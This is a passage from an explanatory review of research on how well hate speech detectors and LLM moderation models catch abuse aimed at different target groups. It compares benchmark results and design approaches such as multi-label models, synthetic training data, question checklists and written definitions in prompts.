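| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's service distinguished sharply between a religion and a political label, while Mistral's hardly did. OpenAI's approach is arguably better under the United Nations definition, but a platform that wants to protect everyone from abuse might prefer Mistral's.

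The systems also disagreed about harmless sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the two researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence praising the group, while the others gave more weight to the praise. All these models are old, and newer ones may classify sentences differently.

*PersonaHate* (2026) tested Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 LLM-written texts. The model caught 85% of the hate about religion, 80% about race, 77% about gender and 73% about sexuality. Scores varied more between individual groups, with an F1 of 0.93 for Christians, 0.74 for men and 0.64 for straight people.

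The second comparison covers newer subjects of hate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.82 on anti-Asian posts but only 0.41 on posts about older people and 0.30 on posts about mask-wearing. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught just 3% of the hateful posts on each of the last two subjects. These low scores may partly reflect how hate speech was defined. The prompt that *PersonaHate* used to label its own data lists race, religion, gender and several other traits, but neither age nor views on masks. If the tested models received the same list, they were following instructions when they missed many of these posts.

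### A representative day on Twitter

All these tests use invented sentences or posts that researchers selected. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used random samples of all tweets posted on September 21, 2022. Three annotators labeled each of 240,000 tweets, 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, compared with 0.29% in the team's later study of a single day. The rate is probably higher in part because *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate.

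*HateDay* tested Perspective, two small LLMs and the most popular open detectors. Average precision, a summary of precision across all levels of recall, was 87% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9% on the *HateDay* dataset. Part of the drop occurs because hate is rarer in *HateDay*, where random guessing would score under 1%, compared with about 69% on HateCheck. No detector had both precision and recall above 50% on *HateDay* in any language or country.

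Tonneau and colleagues counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best detector didn't score it in the top 1% of tweets. Among the missed tweets, political hate was over-represented in 10 of the 12 samples and hate about gender in seven. Religious hate was under-represented in 10 and racial hate in eight.

This pattern roughly matches what researchers have studied. Using Yu and colleagues' counts of datasets, the team found that political hate was more common on Twitter than in research in two thirds of the samples. Gender-based hate was also often more common on Twitter, while religious hate was less common. Detectors did better where the targets in research matched those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference.

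That is good evidence that coverage of targets matters, but it rests on only 12 samples. India, where most religious hate was aimed at Muslims, had a close match and the best result. But it also had the highest share of hateful tweets, 1.7%, which by itself raises average precision. The samples also contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India.

### Bias, difficulty or labels

Many researchers would call a detector biased if its recall or false alarm rate differs between groups. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this inference assumes the labels are right for every group and the posts about every group are equally hard to classify.

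The labels are often wrong. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of 928 false alarms and judged that some were hateful after all, from 2% of Microsoft's to 13% of Perspective's. Labels can also follow different rules for different groups. One dataset that Paschalides and colleagues used doesn't count men, white people or straight people as targets of hate. A detector trained on it would probably ignore a post insulting straight people, and would then lose points on a test that counts such posts as hateful. Llama Guard's low scores for men and straight people could have a similar cause, but nobody has shown this.

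Hateful posts also vary in how hard they are to detect. In *HateDay*, annotators were more likely to have disagreed about the hateful tweets that detectors missed than about the ones they caught. If hate against one group is mostly slurs and hate against another is mostly insinuation, even an unbiased detector would miss more of the insinuation.

Several checks can separate these explanations:

- **Labels:** Have new annotators, including members of the groups concerned, relabel the errors under one definition without seeing the detector's answers. If the gap between groups closes, the labels were the problem.
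- **Difficulty:** Compare the detector with a person who labels the same posts independently. If the person also does worse on one group, posts about that group are probably harder. Comparing only slurs with slurs and stereotypes with stereotypes is another way to test this.
- **Bias:** Change only the group's name, or retrain the same detector on different data. If the errors move while the test sentences stay the same, the detector or its training is responsible.

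Swapping group names to test a detector has a limit, because the swap can change a sentence's meaning. "They should go home" is hostile when said about immigrants but could be kind advice when said about tired nurses. Giving both the same score would make a detector worse without making it fairer. Swap tests therefore work best on plain statements such as "I live with two Muslims", which are harmless whichever group they mention.

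By these standards, the early BERT detectors were biased. They classified the same sentences differently when the target group changed, even though almost nobody disputed the correct labels, and where they did worst depended on the training data. The evidence that the older commercial services were biased is nearly as strong for the word "gay". The cause of the Llama Guard and *HateDay* results is still unknown, because the posts differed as well as the target groups.

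The cause of a detector's uneven errors matters for deciding what to fix, but it matters less to the people affected. If antisemitic posts stay up because they are subtle, Jewish users still see more abuse than you would expect from the detector's average recall. A platform should therefore measure recall for each target group even when it is confident that its detector isn't biased.

A test set also needs enough hateful posts about each group to show whether a detector fails on that group. With 100 such posts about a group, a measured recall of 40% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. With 20 posts, the uncertainty is more than 20 points, and a serious failure could be mistaken for sampling error.

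## Ways to build a detector that covers many targets

A platform that finds its detector failing on one group can label more posts about that group, but it must also decide how to combine the new data with its existing data. Researchers have tried five main designs.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| One detector trained on pooled data | Labelled posts about many groups | Hateful or not |
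| Several target-specific detectors | A separate set of labelled posts for each target | A yes or no for each target |
| One multi-label model | Posts labelled with every target they concern | A score for each target |
| A judgement split into parts | Posts with labels on their parts, or a list of questions | Answers about the parts, which a rule turns into a verdict |
| An LLM with a written definition | A definition and a post | Hateful or not |

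### Pooling posts about many groups

The simplest approach is to merge existing datasets and train one detector on the result. This produces wrong labels when a dataset covers only one target. For example, if a team adds EDOS and treats "not sexist" as "not hateful", the racist comments in EDOS will count as harmless.

Datasets that covered many targets from the start avoid this problem. HateXplain has 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, marked the words that justified their decision, and recorded the groups the post attacked.

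*Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes the larger Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, labelled by 11,143 annotators. Annotators answered ten questions covering a range of hatefulness, instead of a single yes-or-no question, and ticked any of eight traits that the comment was "directed at or about". One trait was national origin or citizenship status, so the corpus, unlike many others, has a label that can cover immigrants.

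Under the "or about" wording, annotators also ticked a trait when a comment supported the group. "Refugees are welcome here" can therefore have the same target label as an attack on refugees, so a detector also needs the hatefulness answers to tell them apart.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus and HateXplain both cover some target groups far better than others. According to *PersonaHate*, the most common group has 12 times as many posts as the least common in Measuring Hate Speech, and 894 times as many in HateXplain.

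### Why one label per post is not enough

Suppose a user writes that Muslim women are too meek to think for themselves. If a dataset allows only one label per post and the annotator chooses religion, the post is treated as an example of text that is not gender-based hate, and a detector trained on it learns not to flag similar posts as misogyny. A platform using these labels to count attacks on women would also omit the post.

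One solution is to give each combination of targets its own label. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* lists an early dataset by Waseem of 6,909 tweets labeled as racism, sexism, both or neither. That works for two targets, but each further target doubles the number of combinations. The eight traits in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus would need 2⁸ = 256 labels, many of which would have few or no examples.

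With multi-label data, annotators can tick both gender and religion for a post that attacks Muslim women. This is much better than having to choose one label, but it still loses some information. A post saying that its writer can't stand Muslims or women would get the same two ticks, although it doesn't single out Muslim women. To distinguish the two posts, annotators would also have to mark which words name the target.

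There is little evidence on how well detectors handle combinations of targets, such as Muslim women. Sachdeva and colleagues tested their model separately on comments with several targets and found that its performance depended heavily on the targets. *PersonaHate* names a single group in each prompt and lists the absence of intersecting identities as a limitation. HateCheck omits them too. A platform that wants to protect Muslim women would therefore have to write or collect its own test posts about them, since good recall for women and good recall for Muslims don't guarantee good recall for Muslim women.

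### Separate detectors or a shared model

A team can train one detector for each target and run them all, so that a post can get several labels. The survey calls this binary relevance. The post about Muslim women would go to a sexism detector and an anti-Muslim detector, and ideally both would flag it. A team can use EDOS as it is to train the sexism detector, because "not sexist" is the right label for a comment that is racist but not sexist. A team can also add a detector for a new target without retraining the others.

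But false alarms add up when several detectors check the same post. If each of four detectors wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of those posts. With 34 detectors, the figure would be 83%. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the combined rates would be lower, but a team can't judge the combined system from the error rates of its parts.

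Separate detectors also don't share what they learn in training. The sexism detector may have been trained on few posts about Muslims, and the anti-Muslim detector may rely mostly on mentions of terrorism, so both could miss the post about meek Muslim women.

Another way is to train one model with an output for each target. A model that assigns a single class usually ends with a softmax step, which makes the scores add up to 1, so a high score for religion forces the score for gender down. Multi-label models instead use a sigmoid function, which gives each target its own score between 0 and 1, so the scores for religion and gender can both be high.

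Multi-task training lets one detector learn from datasets that were labelled separately. The tasks share most of the model, but each has its own output. The label on a racist comment from EDOS then applies only to the sexism output, and the outputs for other targets are trained on other data. One team in the survey trained a model to recognise identity groups alongside its main task, which reduced the model's bias and helped it generalise.

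Of the survey's 24 papers on models, 18 used direct multi-label output, seven used separate detectors, four used combined labels and five used multi-task training; some used more than one method. The survey could not identify the best method because the teams used different datasets and measures. The same output can score very differently depending on the measure. Suppose a system with four possible targets labels the post about Muslim women only as "religion". Subset accuracy, which requires every label to be right, counts this as a failure. Hamming loss, the share of labels that are wrong, is 1 in 4. If most posts have no target, a system that never reports one would also have a low Hamming loss, so the measure is a poor choice for rare hate.

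None of the 24 papers used an LLM such as GPT-4. The survey's search ended in May 2024, so these counts reflect older methods.

### Predicting whom a post is about

Sachdeva and colleagues built a model with separate outputs for the eight traits in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They first removed annotators who failed quality checks, which left 39,565 comments. They then trained RoBERTa on soft labels, which were the share of annotators who ticked each trait.

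The model had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85 for gender, race, sexual orientation and religion. It did worse on national origin, politics, disability and age, which were rarer in the data. It missed targets more often than it reported false ones, particularly for national origin and politics. National origin includes citizenship status, so the model probably often missed comments about immigrants.

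The target model predicts whom a comment is about, but not whether the comment is hateful. A moderation system would have to combine it with a hate detector, and both would have to be right about a comment. If the hate detector catches 80% of attacks on immigrants and the target model recognises 70% of them, the system will catch and correctly label only about 56% of those attacks, assuming their errors are independent.

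Newer models can easily identify the target group when a sentence names it. Paschalides and colleagues tested six configurations of decision models, which choose between fixed answers, on HateCheck. All six had a macro-F1 above 0.92 for identifying the group, and the best reached 0.989. But HateCheck's sentences nearly always name their targets, so a comment that doesn't, such as a German Facebook comment about "this rabble", would be a harder test.

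### Training on one group or on all of them

Labelled posts about rare targets are scarce, so some researchers generate them. *PersonaHate* started with short descriptions of imaginary speakers, some inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan and others taken from a general collection. It used eight LLMs to write each speaker's positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. Six models and moderation tools then judged the texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four agreed.

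This produced 791,283 texts, 13.9% of them hateful, from which the team took a balanced training set of 67,452. Three people also judged a sample of 400 texts, and the majority's judgment matched the automatic label for 87% of them.

The team used this data to compare separate and joint training. They chose 12 groups on which a very small LLM, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters, did badly. They tested it on each group without training, after training on about 2,000 texts about that group, and after training on the full set for all 34 groups. The table gives the F1 scores as percentages.

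| Group attacked | No training | About 2,000 texts on this group | About 67,000 texts on all groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immigrants | 25.5 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Migrant workers | 33.2 | 69.2 | 84.3 |
| Muslims | 37.9 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
| Christians | 33.7 | 37.7 | 86.5 |
| Women | 23.3 | 55.2 | 79.6 |
| Men | 38.5 | 41.1 | 84.5 |
| Black people | 39.3 | 63.4 | 79.6 |
| White people | 30.4 | 45.7 | 81.7 |
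| Asian people | 29.2 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| Gay people | 18.6 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| People with physical disabilities | 9.8 | 57.0 | 75.5 |
| People with cognitive disabilities | 17.6 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| Average | 28.1 | 55.6 | 79.9 |

Joint training gave the best result for every group. The researchers conclude that patterns learned from hate against other groups help with groups where detection is weak. The joint training data also included the group being tested, so this result is consistent with Yoder and colleagues' finding that detectors transfer poorly between groups.

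But the joint model had about 34 times as much training data, so the table can't show how much of its 24-point lead comes from covering more groups. A model this small may also need thousands of examples to learn the task, whichever group they are about. That could explain why 2,000 texts about men or Christians hardly helped.

A fairer test keeps the amount of data fixed. The researchers ran one with another model, DeBERTa, and averaged its F1 over four test sets. With 2,000 texts, going from one group to 34 raised the average by 1.8 points in the paper's table but 0.4 in its body text. With 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 raised it by 2.3 points in the table but 6.7 in the body text. Whichever figures are right, the gains are far below the 24-point lead. The comparison isn't exact, because these gains are in overall performance rather than performance on the weak groups, but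 the amount of data probably explains most of the lead.

Adding data on other groups still seems sensible for a team with little data on one group, because such a team can rarely get 67,000 posts about that group. The gain may be smaller on real posts, since LLMs also wrote the test set. After joint training, the same small model scored 83.4 on that set but only 59.7 on HateXplain, which contains posts written by people.

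Synthetic data can also help with new targets. Researchers generated and labelled 540 texts on six recent subjects of hate, including older people and Russia's war in Ukraine. Training on these texts raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on a separate test of those subjects from 61.0 to 76.7.

### New combinations of target and insult

A detector may miss an insult aimed at a particular group even if its training data covers the group and the insult separately. Comparisons with terrorists, for instance, are usually about Muslims, so a detector trained on them only in that context may miss it when someone calls Hungarians terrorists.

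Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, tried to solve this with training data in which annotators mark the parts of each post. For example, in "artists are parasites", "artists" is the target and "are parasites" is a dehumanising comparison. The post isn't hateful under their rules because being an artist is not a protected characteristic.

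Even with the parts labelled, a model trained on real posts recognised the threat "should be shot" in a post abusing lesbians but missed it in one about Indigenous Australians. The team therefore used LLMs to generate roughly 364,000 posts in which every kind of insult or threat appeared equally often with every target. Many of these posts are deliberately implausible, because realistic ones would bring back the usual stereotypes.

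The TARGET benchmark has eight tests of unfamiliar targets, unfamiliar expressions or both. The unfamiliar targets include pregnant women, veterans, Ukrainians and Puerto Ricans. Models choose among five classes: dehumanising comparisons, threats, other derogatory content, support for hate crimes, and not hateful.

| Model and method | Real posts only | 75% synthetic posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B, choosing a class directly | 46.2 | 49.2 |
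| Gemma 2 9B, labelling the parts first | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a class directly | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, labelling the parts first | 46.5 | 49.0 |

The scores are micro-F1, averaged over the eight tests. When each post has one class, micro-F1 is the percentage of correct answers. The balanced data helped in every case, but only by about three points, and the best model was still wrong about half the time. An expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that only 76% had the right class, so even a flawless detector would score about 76. These labelling errors must account for some of the shortfall, although Calabrese and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task instead.

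After training on the balanced data, the models that labelled the parts first did worse on the two tests made up of posts that reject or condemn hateful statements. They had become better at spotting hateful expressions in unfamiliar contexts, so they flagged more posts that only quoted them. Training on synthetic posts alone lowered performance on real posts by nearly 30 points.

### Asking a checklist of questions

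xList-Hate splits up the judgement without labelling words. Girón and colleagues have an LLM answer each of ten questions separately, without seeing its other answers. The table applies shortened versions of the questions to the post about Muslim women being too meek to think for themselves.

| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Does it target people for a protected characteristic? | Yes |
| Is it derogatory or hostile? | Yes |
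| Does it use a slur? | No |
| Does it dehumanise or vilify them? | No |
| Does it blame them for society's problems? | No |
| Does it call for discrimination or exclusion? | No |
| Does it threaten them or wish them harm? | No |
| Does it encourage or endorse violence? | No |
| Does the writer mean it, rather than quote or mock it? | Yes |
| Would members of the group reasonably feel attacked? | Yes |

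A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, then turns the ten answers into a verdict. It learns the branches from a labelled dataset, so the same answers can lead to different verdicts depending on that dataset's standards. The tree isn't given the name of the group, so it can't learn to associate the word "gay" with hate, although the LLM answering the questions might.

The researchers compared the checklist with asking the LLM directly whether a post was hateful, using eight models and five datasets. The checklist ranked posts better in 37 of the 40 comparisons. However, it had the advantage of examples in its prompts and a tree trained on labelled posts from other datasets, both of which the direct prompt lacked.

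Fine-tuning the same models is a stronger alternative to the checklist. When Girón and colleagues trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, all eight models did better on other datasets with fine-tuning than with the checklist. The checklist did better for five of the eight when they trained on HateXplain and for three when they trained on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The checklist therefore seems most useful when the available training data is narrow.

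The researchers emphasise how much of its original performance each method keeps on new data, which favours methods that start with low performance. With the smallest model, the checklist kept 108% of its performance after training on Measuring Hate Speech, but its average AUC on the other datasets was only 0.68, compared with 0.85 for fine-tuning.

Paschalides and colleagues tested a simpler version with two or three questions and a fixed rule. On three datasets of ordinary or specially written posts, it significantly improved classification in six of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. A small Qwen model improved greatly because it had been flagging almost every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and the question about targets stopped it from flagging general abuse. But one wrong answer can block a correct verdict, and recall for another model, Decider, fell from 0.76 to 0.17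 on HateCheck.

Some of the gains could also come from changing how readily a model flags posts. When the researchers adjusted the direct method's flagging threshold on 200 labelled posts, the questions did better than it in only one of nine comparisons and worse in three.

A checklist shows a moderator which answers led to a verdict. But neither version records which group a post attacks, so a platform that wants to track its performance by target would need to add that question.

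### Writing the definition into the prompt

An LLM's prompt can also include a whole policy. If this worked reliably, a platform could protect a new group by adding a few words to the policy. Paschalides and colleagues tested this with seven models on four datasets. In early experiments, they compared prompts with and without a general definition, using the same definition for every model. Adding the definition changed macro-F1 by anywhere from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 23.6. Both extremes came from small Qwen models, on different datasets.

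The researchers left these results out of their main analysis and didn't test them for significance, because none of the datasets had been labelled under the general definition. In the main analysis, they gave the models each dataset's own definition and label descriptions. This significantly helped in eight of 28 comparisons, hurt in eight and had no clear effect in 12. It changed up to 28% of a model's answers, but not consistently for the better. The two GPT models weren't part of this comparison, so it doesn't show how well the strongest LLMs follow a definition.

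Even a perfect model could not match all four datasets with a single definition, because their rules conflict. The table applies three of them. The Dynamic dataset contains texts that people wrote to fool detectors.

| Post | Dynamic | HateCheck | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls straight people disgusting | Not hateful, since it excludes them as targets | Hateful, since it protects sexual orientation | Hateful, if sexual orientation is innate |
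| Calls poor people vermin | Hateful, since it includes class | Not hateful, since class isn't on its list | Probably not hateful, since class isn't innate |
| Calls immigrants vermin | Hateful, since it includes immigration status | Hateful, since it treats immigrants as a protected group | Unclear, since immigration status isn't innate |

Whatever a detector answers about the first post, it will be wrong under either Dynamic's rules or HateCheck's. More generally, if two sets of rules disagree about a share *d* of the same posts, a detector that gives each post one answer can be right under only one set for each disputed post. Its average accuracy under the two sets can therefore be at most:

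1 − *d*/2

With disagreement on 10% of posts, the limit is 95%. If a model scores lower after a definition is added, it may have applied that definition correctly while the dataset was labeled under a different one.

Giving each dataset its own definition should remove this conflict, but the labels also depend on how annotators understood their instructions. HateXplain's instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues had to use Davidson and colleagues' definition instead. A model can follow a written definition exactly and still disagree with annotators who applied it loosely or never saw it.

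A platform can avoid much of this uncertainty by labelling a sample of posts under its own policy and testing the prompt on that sample. If the policy treats targets differently, as Meta's does for migrants and nationalities, the test should also check that the model applies the right rule to each.
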